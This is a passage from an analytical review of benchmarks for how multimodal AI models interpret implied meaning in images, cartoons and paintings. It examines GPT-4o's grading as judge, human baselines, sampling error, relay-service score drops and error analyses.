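To check GPT-4o's grading, Zhang and Niu recruited 16 bilingual PhD students and researchers, who graded model answers for 25 English and 25 Chinese images on the same scale. Zhang and Niu then dropped the highest and lowest human grades for each answer and averaged the rest. GPT-4o's grade was within one point of this average for 95.7% of answers. In the MetaphorStar README, Zhang, Niu and Li report 98.7% agreement between humans and GPT-4o but don't explain why this figure is higher.

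One point is a wide tolerance on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would agree with any human average between 2 and 4, and one that always scored exactly one point too high would agree 100% of the time. The check therefore shows that GPT-4o rarely confuses a very good answer with a very bad one, but not whether it ranks two decent answers correctly or favours a certain style by up to a point.

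Zhang and Niu acknowledge this limit, saying that the check validates "coarse alignment only, not fine discrimination". In the MetaphorStar paper, however, Zhang, Niu and Li write that MetaphorStar-32B "significantly" outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro, with a score of 3.94 against 3.82. Over 50 answers, that difference equals one extra point on each of six answers. A better check would give the judge and the human graders pairs of answers, without identifying the models that wrote them, and report how often both prefer the same answer. Zhang and Niu leave such a comparison to future work.

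### Whether the judge rewards long answers

Zhang, Niu and Li found signs of a bias toward length in their own results. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and the first followed by the second. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 984 pieces of reasoning written by Claude 3.7. In reinforcement learning, it tried its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones.

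| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | True-or-false sets | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| Fine-tuning | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 56% | 28% | 3.66 |

Both fine-tuned versions fell from 46% to 28% on multiple choice, yet they got the two highest grades for open answers. Zhang, Niu and Li call the high grades an artefact. They say fine-tuning trained the models to write long answers that mix several viewpoints, some contradictory, and that GPT-4o wrongly graded this as depth. GPT-4o already had instructions to ignore length, so if this explanation is right, the instructions were not enough.

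The explanation is plausible, but Zhang, Niu and Li don't test it. They don't report how long the answers were or how the grades change when the answers are shortened. The multiple-choice scores could also be misleading. The fine-tuned models improved on the true-or-false sets, which is odd if they had become worse at understanding images. Their training examples all ended in "true" or "false", so they may have struggled to produce a letter from A to F, and unreadable answers would count as wrong. Without the rate of unreadable answers, we can't tell how much of the fall to 28% was a loss of understanding.

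Another worry is that a system could raise its grade by mentioning what the rubric lists. Zhang and Niu's method, Let Androids Dream, has a model write down keywords about emotion, domain and rhetoric, three of the judge's five aspects, before it interprets the image. They point out that another version, with the same keywords but a different search tool, got lower grades in both languages. This suggests that the keywords don't explain the method's whole advantage, but because both versions had them, the comparison shows little about how much they helped.

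### When the formats disagree

Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the largest gap between its multiple-choice and open-answer results. It answered 72% of the English multiple-choice questions correctly, close to Gemini 3.0 Pro's 76%, but its open answers averaged 1.56 out of 5, the lowest English grade of any model. LLaVA-1.5-7B received a higher grade despite being at chance on multiple choice.

| Model | True-or-false sets | Multiple choice | Open answers |
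|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 74% | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50% | 72% | 1.56 |
| InternVL3-78B | 36% | 70% | 3.42 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 62% | 66% | 3.16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 3.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 16% | 2.06 |

In the MetaphorStar paper, Zhang, Niu and Li suggest that Qwen2.5-VL-72B was trained too much on multiple-choice formats and too little on open writing. That doesn't fit well with its Chinese results, where its open answers averaged a respectable 3.12. Zhang and Niu, who report the same scores, now write that they did not identify the cause. If the judge gave whole-number grades, an average of 1.56 over 50 answers means at least 22 got a 1, the lowest possible grade. So many 1s could point to a technical fault, such as answers that were cut off or ignored the question.

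The disagreement goes beyond this one model. Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, from 1 for identical orders to 0 for unrelated ones. For the 22 models in the MetaphorStar comparison that Zhang, Niu and Li did not train, the correlation is about 0.61 between true-or-false sets and multiple choice, 0.55 between multiple choice and open answers, and 0.53 between true-or-false sets and open answers. Much of this agreement comes from models that do badly on all three formats. Among the 16 models that scored at least 60% on multiple choice, the correlation between multiple choice and open answers is only about 0.31.

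The 50 images in TFQ-Bench-Lite and the 50 English images in S100 have identical breakdowns by domain and image type, so they are probably the same images, and different pictures are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Chance explains some of it, since GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are seven questions apart on multiple choice. But newer models show a similar pattern. Of the eight that Zhang and Niu tested in September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus tied for first on English multiple choice, at 88%, but came sixth and fifth on English open answers.

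Web search also affects the formats differently. Zhang and Niu compared systems with and without general search tools and found that search raised multiple-choice accuracy in five of six cases, while open grades stayed flat or fell. With search, GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy on the Chinese questions rose from 58% to 66%, but its open grade fell from 3.76 to 3.28. Zhang and Niu suggest that a fact about one element of an image can rule out a wrong option without explaining how the elements fit together.

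The strongest models do not rank in a similar order across the three formats, as they should if a single capacity, such as theory of mind, largely determined all three scores. Each score must also depend heavily on other things, such as eliminating options, avoiding small slips or writing in a style that GPT-4o rates highly, so it is risky to infer from one format that models lack the capacity. For example, Zhang, Niu and Li treat Gemini 3.0 Pro's true-or-false score as a sign of severe deficiency, but its open answers averaged close to 4, which means "largely consistent with the standard answer" on the judge's scale.

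## How far models fall short of people

Of the three formats, only multiple choice has a human baseline, a score from people that researchers compare with the models' scores. In the first measurements, from 2024, people scored much higher than the models.

| | II-Bench | CII-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the original paper | Qwen-VL-MAX, 74.8% | Qwen2-VL-72B, 64.4% |
| Average person | 90.3% | 78.2% |
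| Best person | 98.2% | 81.0% |
| Best model's distance from the average person | 15.5 points | 13.8 points |

### Who the people were

The II-Bench average is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues describe the human test in one sentence, which omits the number of participants, their background, and whether they could look things up.

At least one person apparently answered the whole test set, because the best participant's scores convert into whole numbers of questions: 573 of 585 on life, 84 of 85 on art, 453 of 461 on society, 148 of 152 on psychology, and all of the other 116. That makes 1,374 of 1,399, or 98.2%, and the scores by emotion add up to the same total. Answering every question would take about 23 hours at a minute each, and it is unclear whether the other participants did so.

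The three Chinese PhD students whom Zhang and colleagues tested on CII-Bench probably did not answer exactly the same questions as the models. All the multimodal models' politics scores are multiples of 1/24, so they must have had 24 politics questions. No score out of 24 rounds to the best student's 89.5%, but 17 out of 19 does. The students' average of 87.7% also matches 50 out of 57, or three people answering 19 questions each. Similarly, the environment scores fit 50 questions for the students and 58 for the models. Perhaps the students took an earlier version of the test. The difference probably explains little of the 13.8-point gap, but it means the students' and models' scores are not strictly comparable.

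The small number of students matters more. The best scored 81.0%, so the other two averaged 76.8%. Even if those two had identical scores, a standard 95% confidence interval for Chinese PhD students in general would run from about 72% to 84%. The students' lead over the models still looks reliable, because none of the three can have scored below 72.6%, which is higher than the score of any model in the paper.

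Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent before comparisons between people and AI can be meaningful, and they offer a checklist for reporting them. The II-Bench baseline is a good example of the problem.

"Human level" means something different on each benchmark. On CII-Bench it is the average score of three highly educated people from the culture that produced the images, while on II-Bench it is the average of a group that the paper does not describe. Neither figure measures how a typical adult would do. An average also hides the spread, so a model could score well below it and still match some of the humans. If three people took the II-Bench test, for example, the two lower scorers averaged 86.4%, and one of them could have scored about 80%.

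### Where the gap was widest

Qwen2-VL-72B fell furthest short of people in an area other than Chinese traditional culture. Zhang and colleagues emphasise models' low raw scores in Chinese traditional culture, but people also did poorly on it.

| CII-Bench domain | Average person | Qwen2-VL-72B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 81.0% | 61.7% | 19.3 |
| Society | 82.7% | 68.0% | 14.7 |
| Politics | 87.7% | 79.2% | 8.5 |
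| Environment | 84.0% | 75.9% | 8.1 |
| Art | 67.7% | 61.2% | 6.5 |
| Chinese traditional culture | 65.9% | 59.9% | 6.0 |

The gap between people and the model was largest for images about everyday life, which were hard mainly for the model, and smallest for traditional culture, because people also found the classical paintings hard. The everyday-life questions are therefore better evidence of what people could do in 2024 that models couldn't.

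On II-Bench, the gap between Qwen-VL-MAX and people varied widely with the type of picture. The model scored 84.3% on memes, 5.3 points below the average person, but 65.1% on illustrations, 25.2 points below. People averaged about 90% on both. The pattern was reversed on CII-Bench, where Qwen2-VL-72B trailed people by 16.3 points on memes and 10.0 on illustrations. One possible reason is that training data contain many more explanations of English memes than of Chinese ones, though neither team tested this.

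Models' scores also dropped more than people's on harder images. On II-Bench, people scored 90.7% on the images labelled easy and 88.5% on those labelled hard, while Qwen-VL-MAX fell from 77.4% to 66.2%.

### The full test sets since 2024

Within weeks, the gap between models and the average person on II-Benchaqrrowed from the original 15.5 points to 9.4. On 25 June 2024, the month of their preprint, Liu and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 80.9%, to the leaderboard on their project page, *An Image Implication Understanding Benchmark for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). Zhang and Niu have since published full-set results for several other models.

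| Model | II-Bench | CII-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9% | 54.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-8B | 70.0% | 46.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.2% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 64.5% |
| Average person | 90.3% | 78.2% |

Zhang and Niu report the same GPT-4o scores as the original benchmark papers, so they probably copied the scores instead of running the model again.

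Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, did no better on II-Bench than its 2024 predecessor. On CII-Bench it scored more than ten points higher than that predecessor but only matched Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model of 2024. It scored 9.3 points below the average person on II-Bench and 13.7 points below on CII-Bench. The margins of error on its scores are about 2 and 3 points, so chance in the choice of test questions does not explain either gap.

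### Newer models on S100

The most recent scores are from September 2026, when Zhang and Niu tested eight models on S100, their set of 50 English and 50 Chinese questions. The models had no search tools or other help.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 58% |
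| Grok 4.6 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% | 54% |

None of the eight is among the strongest models of December 2026, so these scores don't show the limit of what AI can do.

The scores in the table may not be comparable with the human averages, because Zhang and Niu report no human scores for S100 and chose its images for variety and for rich visual and cultural content, not at random. If they were comparable, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be about two points short of people in English, and five of the eight models would score within a question or two of people, or higher, in Chinese.

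Their selection made the English half of S100 harder for models than the full II-Bench, and seems to have made the Chinese half easier than the full CII-Bench. Five models have scores on both S100 and the full sets, namely GPT-4o-mini and the four in the previous table other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they scored about 11 points lower on the English half than on all of II-Bench, and about 5 points higher on the Chinese half than on all of CII-Bench.

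Questions that are harder for models are not necessarily harder for people, as the II-Bench difficulty labels showed. People might score 80% or 90% on the English half of S100. Researchers could find out in an afternoon with a few dozen volunteers, since each would answer only 50 questions.

**Sampling error.** A score on 50 questions is also imprecise. If a model would get a share p of all similar questions right, its score on n of them will usually fall within this margin of p:

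margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

"Usually" here means 95% of the time. The margin is about 12 points for a score of 74% on 50 questions, and about 2 points for a score of 81% on the 1,399 questions of II-Bench. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

Zhang and Niu's figure of 11 to 13 points comes from a slightly more accurate formula, the Wilson interval. The margin is slightly smaller for scores near 100%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 88%, the interval runs from about 76% to 94%. Even if the questions were typical of II-Bench, the model's true accuracy could be at the human average or well below it.

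The September 2026 scores have another problem, which more questions wouldn't fix. Zhang and Niu ran these models through the same third-party service, or relay, that cut GPT-4o's English score from 74% to 52% (from 37 right answers to 26). GPT-4o's Chinese score fell less, from 58% to 52%.

Sampling error in the sense above can't be the reason, since the questions were the same. The prompts and the temperature setting (which controls how random a model's answers are) were also the same. Nor did the relay simply lose the images, because each model could describe the text and costumes in one of the comics. That leaves at least three possibilities:

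- The relay may have served a different version of GPT-4o.
- The model may have refused more often, and Zhang and Niu counted refusals as wrong.
- Some of the drop may be luck, because they ran each question only once and GPT-4o's answers vary between runs.

The open-answer grades make the drop more puzzling. In English, where multiple-choice scores dropped most, GPT-4o's open-answer grade hardly changed (2.94 to 2.88). In Chinese, it fell from 3.76 to 3.06. A generally weaker version of the model should have done worse on both formats in both languages.

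Other models may have lost points in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhang and Niu tested in their original setup, scored 82% in Chinese, while its successor scored 54% through the relay. GPT-5.4 scored 72% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58%. Two companies are unlikely to have released new models that were so much worse at Chinese images. The Gemini scores, by contrast, rose slightly between versions 3.0 and 3.1. A faulty service is much more likely to lower a model's score than to raise it, so the high scores in the table are more reliable than the low ones.

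### Whether scores have levelled off near 80%

On the full II-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.0%. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, reached 81.2% when Zhang and Niu gave it web search and a series of preparatory steps. These close scores look like a ceiling, which could have several causes.

Some answers in the benchmark's key are debatable. One II-Bench image parodies the Great Seal of the United States to mourn the closure of the online game Club Penguin. GPT-4V answered that the parody exaggerates the event by likening it to monumental moments in history. Many people would accept that as well as the answer in the key, which is that the parody shows the game's importance to players by treating its closure as a national event.

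If flawed answer keys kept models at 81%, they should lower people's scores too, but the best participant missed only 25 questions. Even if all 25 keys were wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the better answer every time, its score would rise only to 82.8%. Questions with two equally good answers could be more common, because a person would match the key on about half of them by luck. But 25 misses would then imply about 50 such questions, which is under 4% of the test.

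A flawed question doesn't always lower a model's score. In one II-Bench item, the question is about the colours in a cartoon of snow in November and April, but all six options are about something else, mostly how different countries deal with snow. GPT-4V still chose the answer marked correct.

The answer key could matter much more on CII-Bench, because none of the three students scored above 81.0%. A model that matched the best of them would still be marked wrong on about a fifth of the questions.

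Refusals and unreadable answers had a small effect on scores in 2024. When Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of GPT-4V's mistakes, 4% were refusals and 1% were errors in extracting the answer. In one refusal, the model replied that it could not see the picture. In one extraction error, its response favored the correct option, B, but also discussed others, and the software recorded F. GPT-4V got about 34% of the questions wrong, so the two categories together lowered its score by less than two percentage points.

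About 4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses on CII-Bench failed or contained no readable answer. Leaving those out would have a similar effect, raising its score from 54.1% to 56.5%. Refusals could explain a larger share of the errors in the 2026 relay runs, and counting each model's refusals would show whether they do.

The illustrations are the best evidence that some of the questions were hard for models. All four commercial models in the original II-Bench study scored below 67% on illustrations and about 80% or more on memes, while the average person scored around 90% on both. Errors in the answer key would have lowered the human score on illustrations too, and there is no obvious reason why models would refuse to answer so much more often on illustrations.

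Some mistakes are also hard to attribute to flaws in the test. GPT-4V named the wrong letters when asked how a logo forms a clock out of the letters of the word "clock". When shown a picture of the word "no" made up of many copies of "yes", it chose an answer about expressing refusal through affirmative words. It missed the reference to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks.

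The test's real difficulty explains why models fell short in 2024, but not why their scores would have stopped rising since. The most likely explanation is that the apparent ceiling depends on two models from one company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% on the English half of S100 in Zhang and Niu's original setup, behind GPT-4o (74%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (76%). Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 88% through the relay. If a model with 64% on S100 gets 81% on the full II-Bench, a model with 88% would probably do better than 81%. Four of the five models with both scores did better on the full II-Bench than on S100, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was only 1.4 points lower.

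Running Gemini 3.1 Pro or a newer model on all 1,399 questions would show how close it comes to 90.3%, which is not yet known. It would also help to compare which questions the systems near 81% got wrong. If they all missed the same ones, those questions would be worth rechecking, but if each missed different ones, the ceiling near 81% would be a coincidence.

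## Whether models describe images better than they interpret them

To show that models understand surface content but miss implication, researchers have to ask models and people about both, using the same images. Questions about implication may be harder for people too, so a model's lower score on them doesn't by itself show a particular weakness in interpretation. The gap between models and people also has to be wider on implication than on surface content.

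Two benchmarks allow this comparison, and their results differ. On DEEPEVAL, GPT-4V nearly matched people on surface content but fell far behind them on implication. On InsightVision, a larger Chinese benchmark, GPT-4o was far behind people on both, by about the same margin.

### The DEEPEVAL comparison

Yang and colleagues had annotators write a description (about 50 words), a title (about six words) and an explanation of the deeper meaning (about 37 words) for each of their 1,001 cartoons. Each text became the right answer to a four-option question about the cartoon, on which random guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested ten models with three wordings of the prompt and averaged the results.

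| | Description | Title | Deeper meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 96.5% | 55.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78.8% | 47.7% | 28.3% |
| CogVLM | 72.8% | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 59.4% | 36.7% | 15.8% |
| Fuyu-8B | 29.9% | 26.5% | 17.4% |
| People | 100% | 94% | 93% |

GPT-4V scored 3.5 points below people on descriptions, 39 below on titles and 30 below on deeper meaning. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

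Debatable answer keys are also less of a worry with DEEPEVAL than with II-Bench. Two inspectors checked every annotation, and Yang and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70. The II-Bench and CII-Bench papers don't report a comparable figure. Yang and colleagues also dropped cartoons whose meaning stayed unclear after two rounds of annotation, so DEEPEVAL covers only cartoons with a fairly clear message.

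The results by category also fit the claim. Yang and colleagues sorted the cartoons into six categories, such as humorous, inspiring and satirical. Description scores were similar across the categories, but scores on deeper meaning varied and were especially low for satire. This suggests that the difficulty with satire was not in seeing the images.

The title scores are harder to explain. Yang and colleagues intended the three tasks to get progressively deeper, with titles in the middle. GPT-4V did worse on titles than on deeper meaning, but people did about equally well on both. The researchers suggest that the deeper-meaning options, which were longer than the titles, gave GPT-4V more detail to work with. If so, its scores depended on the length of the options as well as the depth of the question.

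### Whether the wrong options explain the gap

The description task was easier than it sounds. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write the wrong answers by changing words in the right one, then checked the results by hand. One example they gave ChatGPT to imitate is based on a cartoon of three queues. Many people are waiting in the queue named "Critic", fewer in "Talker" and nobody in "Doer". The altered version replaces the queues with cats and the people with toys, so a model can reject it if it detects that the picture contains no cats.

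A model might not even need the picture to choose the right answer. Each distractor is an edited copy of the right answer, so the right answer will often share more words with the other three options than any distractor does. It is also likely to be the most coherent, since the edits can produce odd descriptions, such as cats that "play in an endless loop". Yang and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much these hints helped.

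They made the distractors for deeper meaning differently. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to find explanations of other cartoons that seemed to fit the current one. ChatGPT removed any that were too close to the right answer, and the best three of the rest became the distractors. A model that matches words to pictures without following the cartoon's point could easily choose one of these. People mostly avoided them, scoring 93%.

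The two tasks therefore differ in more than depth, and GPT-4V's 33-point drop between them can't all be due to trouble with implication. Its description score would probably have been lower if the distractors had been as hard as those in the implication task.

The weakest models raise another doubt, because their scores reveal little about how much of a cartoon's meaning they understood. Random guessing on 1,001 questions would usually score between 22% and 28%, but Fuyu-8B and both versions of InstructBLIP scored below 18% on deeper meaning. A lack of understanding can't alone explain scores worse than guessing. Perhaps many of their responses contained no readable choice. Rewording the prompt did affect some models, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's description score varied by about 14 points either way. But InstructBLIP-13B got 59.4% of the description questions right in the same format, with longer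 options, so the CLIP-selected distractors may also have drawn it away from the right answer.

In an experiment without distractors, Yang and colleagues had five of the open models write descriptions, titles and interpretations, and GPT-4 judged whether each was consistent with the human text. Depending on the model, it judged 51% to 84% of descriptions consistent, but only 27% to 32% of deeper meanings. This is better evidence for the claim than the multiple-choice scores, since no wrong options could have caused the difference. It isn't conclusive, because good interpretations of a cartoon may differ more often than good descriptions do. The experiment also included no human scores and did not test GPT-4V.

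The numbers are also strangely close to the multiple-choice scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave the right deeper meaning 26.8% of the time in its own words and chose it 25.7% of the time from four options. If it knew the meaning of 26.8% of the cartoons and guessed on the rest, it should have scored about 45% on multiple choice:

0.268 + 0.732 × 0.25 ≈ 0.45

The other four models show the same mismatch. The close agreement suggests either that the distractors misled the models or that GPT-4 accepted many vague answers, though Yang and colleagues treat it as support for their results.

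In a sample of 200 cartoons, GPT-4V chose the right deeper meaning for 71.0% of the 126 that contained text but only 42.5% of the 74 that did not. Words in a picture are surface content, and they often state part of the message, so GPT-4V's overall score of 63.1% may overstate how well it interpreted the pictures themselves. However, the wordless cartoons may have been harder for everyone, and there are no human scores for the two groups to check this.

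### A second comparison with a different result

Yin, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *InsightVision*, tested models on 16,220 four-option questions in Chinese about 2,500 cartoons. The cartoons came from Cartoon Movement, a website that was also one of the sources for DEEPEVAL. There are four kinds of question:

- **Surface content**, such as which tool a man is holding.
- **Symbols**, such as what an angel in the picture stands for.
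- **Background knowledge**, such as what it means that Jesus drove the merchants from the temple with a whip.
- **Implicit meaning**, which is the message of the cartoon as a whole.

As in DEEPEVAL, people answered 100 questions of each kind.

| | Surface content | Symbols | Background | Implicit meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.3% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 60.1% |
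| People | 98.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's distance from people | 16.0 points | 7.2 points | 6.2 points | 14.7 points |

Every model did much worse on implicit meaning than on the other questions, as Yin and colleagues stress, but so did people. From surface content to implicit meaning, GPT-4o's score dropped by 22.7 points and people's by 24. Qwen2-VL-72B was further behind people on surface content (18.7 points) than on implicit meaning (13.9). Judging by these figures, the models had no special difficulty with implication.

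The human score for implicit meaning has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true gap between GPT-4o and people on those questions could be anywhere from about 6 to 23 points. That range is consistent with models being moderately better at describing images than at interpreting them, but not with a contrast as sharp as DEEPEVAL's.

Differences in the questions explain much of the disagreement. DEEPEVAL took its wrong meanings from other cartoons, whereas all four options in InsightVision usually concern the same picture. In one example, a man draws a target around an arrow that has already hit a wall. One option is about people who redefine standards to hide their lack of achievement, and another is about people who redefine success by their own standards. This similarity helps explain why people scored 74% on such questions and 93% on DEEPEVAL's.

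The surface questions in InsightVision are also harder than average by design. Yin and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of 16 models answered them correctly and left out the easiest level. If models found a larger share of the surface questions easy, this step removed more of those than of the others, which would lower the models' surface scores while hardly affecting people's. The 16-point gap on surface content is therefore probably too large, just as the 3.5-point gap in DEEPEVAL is probably too small.

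The scores for symbols are the most surprising. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B did about as well on what things in a picture stood for as on what the picture showed, and both were much closer to people on symbols than on surface content. These results suggest that models recognise the parts of a picture and know the usual symbols but fail to work out what they mean together. They don't fit the broader idea that models see what is there but don't know what it means.

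Models that describe images better also tend to interpret them better. Across the 13 models for which Yin and colleagues report scores, the correlation between surface-content and implicit-meaning scores is about 0.98. It is still about 0.93 without the two weakest models, which would otherwise dominate it. Larger models tend to be better at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that better seeing leads to better interpretation. But no model in the group described cartoons very well and interpreted them very badly compared with the others.

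### What the mistakes were

The error analyses for II-Bench and CII-Bench also bear on the claim. Their categories differ, but most fall into two groups.

| | GPT-4V on II-Bench | GPT-4o on CII-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface content** | **32%** | **47%** |
| Overlooked something visible | 11% | 36% |
| Misread something visible | 21% | 11% |
| **Interpretation** | **63%** | **53%** |
| Misread the metaphor | 36% | No such category |
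| Read too much into the image | No such category | 25% |
| Stopped at the surface | 15% | 12% |
| Lacked cultural knowledge | No such category | 16% |
| Reasoned badly | 12% | No such category |
| **Refusals and unreadable answers** | **5%** | **No such category** |

Mistakes about surface content made up nearly half of the sampled GPT-4o errors on CII-Bench and a third of the sampled GPT-4V errors on II-Bench, though they should be rare if models were good at surface content. GPT-4o got about 45% of the CII-Bench questions wrong in the setting that Zhang and colleagues analysed, so it got roughly 21% of all questions wrong because it missed or misread something visible. The same calculation for GPT-4V on II-Bench gives about 11%. Both figures are rough, partly because Zhang and colleagues examined only 100 mistakes.

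The "stopped at the surface" category of errors comes closest to matching the claim that models describe images better than they interpret them, but it is among the smaller categories. On CII-Bench, GPT-4o read too much into an image about twice as often as it read too little.

The clearest case of superficial reading involves a drawing of a campaign against extravagance, in which a helicopter and a crane hold up an enormous banner for collecting ten thousand signatures above a dense crowd. The drawing mocks the campaign for being a huge waste itself. GPT-4o correctly identified the helicopter, crane, banner and crowd but, as the claim predicts, took the scene at face value and chose an answer about people and technology working together against waste.

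Other examples are harder to classify. In one, a woman at work faces a giant red tie in the shape of a snake. GPT-4o missed the criticism of how women are treated at work, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its overlooking the snake. But one of the answer options says that the tie looks like a giant snake, and GPT-4o rejected that comparison as far-fetched, which looks more like a mistake of interpretation.

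Another picture shows a man holding hands with his mother, who is red, and his wife, who is green. The man is a mixture of both colours. GPT-4o did not identify any conflict and chose an answer about the man as a bridge between generations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Chinese cultural knowledge. But jokes about wives and mothers-in-law are not unique to China, and GPT-4o never mentioned the colours, so overlooking them is at least as good an explanation.

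Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap in II-Bench, writing that overlooked details can lead to misread metaphors. They give one of their printed examples both labels, but their percentages add up to 100, so they must have counted each mistake in the sample under only one. Neither team reports how often two annotators chose the same label, so a different group of annotators might have produced quite different percentages.

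Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly about details it had overlooked, and found that it could often answer correctly, though they give no figure. In those cases, the model could see the detail but did not use it when choosing an answer. It is unclear whether that is a failure to see or to interpret. A picture contains far more details than anyone could mention, and a viewer decides which ones matter partly by guessing what the picture is about. In the family picture, the colours of the clothes matter only because the artist used them to show a conflict.

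A model can misread what an image shows and still come close to the right interpretation. One image shows a couple kissing, with a tiny man smoking on a balcony at the back of the kissing man's head. GPT-4o mistook the tiny man for someone operating a lever, but still answered that love makes people lose their rational judgement. This is close to the answer in the key, that too much love leaves no room to think alone.

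*Humor in Pixels* reports the same kind of mismatch with online comics. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes put the panels in the right order and matched them with the right text but still failed to explain the joke. The researchers also suggest that a model may not need to get the order perfectly right to understand the humour. These are individual cases involving models from 2024, but they are evidence against the simple view that a model first describes an image and then interprets the description.

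### The study of Chinese paintings

GPT-4o's average grade of 2.71 out of 5 for describing the paintings in CII-Bench is weak evidence of how well it understands their implications, because the scale also gives credit for plain description. GPT-4o graded its own answers against human-written descriptions and interpretations. The grading covered surface information, aesthetic characteristics, brush and ink technique, culture and history, and deep implications.

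A score of 2 means a fairly complete description with limited background, and a 3 means a comprehensive description with some background but little analysis. An answer with detailed description and in-depth analysis earns a 4 even if it misunderstands what the painting implies, and only a 5 requires the right implication. An answer that identified the implication correctly but ignored the brushwork and the history might get a 2.

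An average of 2.71 suggests that GPT-4o's responses covered content more fully than analysis. But the missing analysis could have been about composition, technique or the artist's period. If GPT-4o was asked only for a description, it may also have left out points it could have made. Zhang and colleagues report no grades for people on this scale, so we don't know whether an ordinary educated viewer would do better.

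The grades also did not fall steadily with difficulty. Paintings that annotators had labelled easy averaged 3.0, medium ones 3.2 and hard ones 2.35. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 51.8% in the traditional culture domain, only slightly below its overall 54.1%, while people scored about 12 points lower in that domain than overall. Neither comparison suggests that GPT-4o is especially weak at interpreting paintings.

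### Whether the gap persists in newer models

The two paired comparisons of description and interpretation, in DEEPEVAL and InsightVision, used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer studies show that models still trail people at interpretation, but most of them don't include a matching test of how well the models describe surface content.

The satire dataset *YesBut* looks well suited to a paired test. As *SatireDecoder* (2025) explains, each image shows a normal scene on the left and a conflicting scene on the right, with no caption, and the satire comes from the contrast. A researcher could ask a model what each half shows and then what the two halves mean together. The original evaluation scored written descriptions by how closely their wording matched reference texts, which can penalise a correct description in different words and reward a wrong one in similar words. *Semantic Similarity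 is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (2026) warns against relying on such scores, after an experiment in which models invented details when describing comics.

The *YesBut* images have no captions, but some contain writing, which seemed to help models explain the satire. Across five models and four measures, models did better on images with text in 15 of 20 comparisons. GPT-4V also scored higher on DEEPEVAL cartoons that contain words.

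Another benchmark, also called YesBut, is a set of two-panel comics whose panels contradict each other, according to *One missing piece in Vision and Language* (2024), a survey of research on comics. On the benchmark's successor, YesBut-v2, Qwen3.5-27B was the best model on both of the following tasks, according to *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026).

| YesBut-v2 task | Qwen3.5-27B | People | Distance |
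|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the moral | 84.7% | 91.3% | 6.6 points |
| Choosing the title | 83.3% | 97.5% | 14.2 points |

As in DEEPEVAL, Qwen3.5-27B was further behind people on titles than on the longer statements of meaning. Both gaps are much smaller than GPT-4V's on DEEPEVAL, which were 39 points for titles and 30 for meanings. This is only a hint of progress because the cartoons and distractors differ, but Qwen3.5-27B is a mid-sized model, and a stronger one might do better.

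The survey concludes that models often recognise the main objects in an image but struggle to infer the intended joke. The YesBut-v2 scores support the claim about jokes but can't support the one about recognising objects, because both tasks test interpretation.

The gap between models and people is wider on other kinds of image. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, the best of nine models chose the right concept for 65.9% of 2,000 images, compared with 86.9% for people. One image shows an old man, an hourglass and a child in the sand. The answer is "age", and the distractors are "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability". The researchers chose distractors that were close to the answer in meaning or had similar-looking images, and they acknowledge that some ambiguity remains.

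In a sample of 250 responses, models and people both did best on images where a symbol stood for the concept, as a dove stands for peace, and worst on images where the objects only tend to appear alongside the concept.

| Link between image and concept | Models | People | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 76.3% | 92.1% | 15.8 points |
| Cultural | 66.6% | 88.3% | 21.7 points |
| Contextual | 54.5% | 75.2% | 20.7 points |

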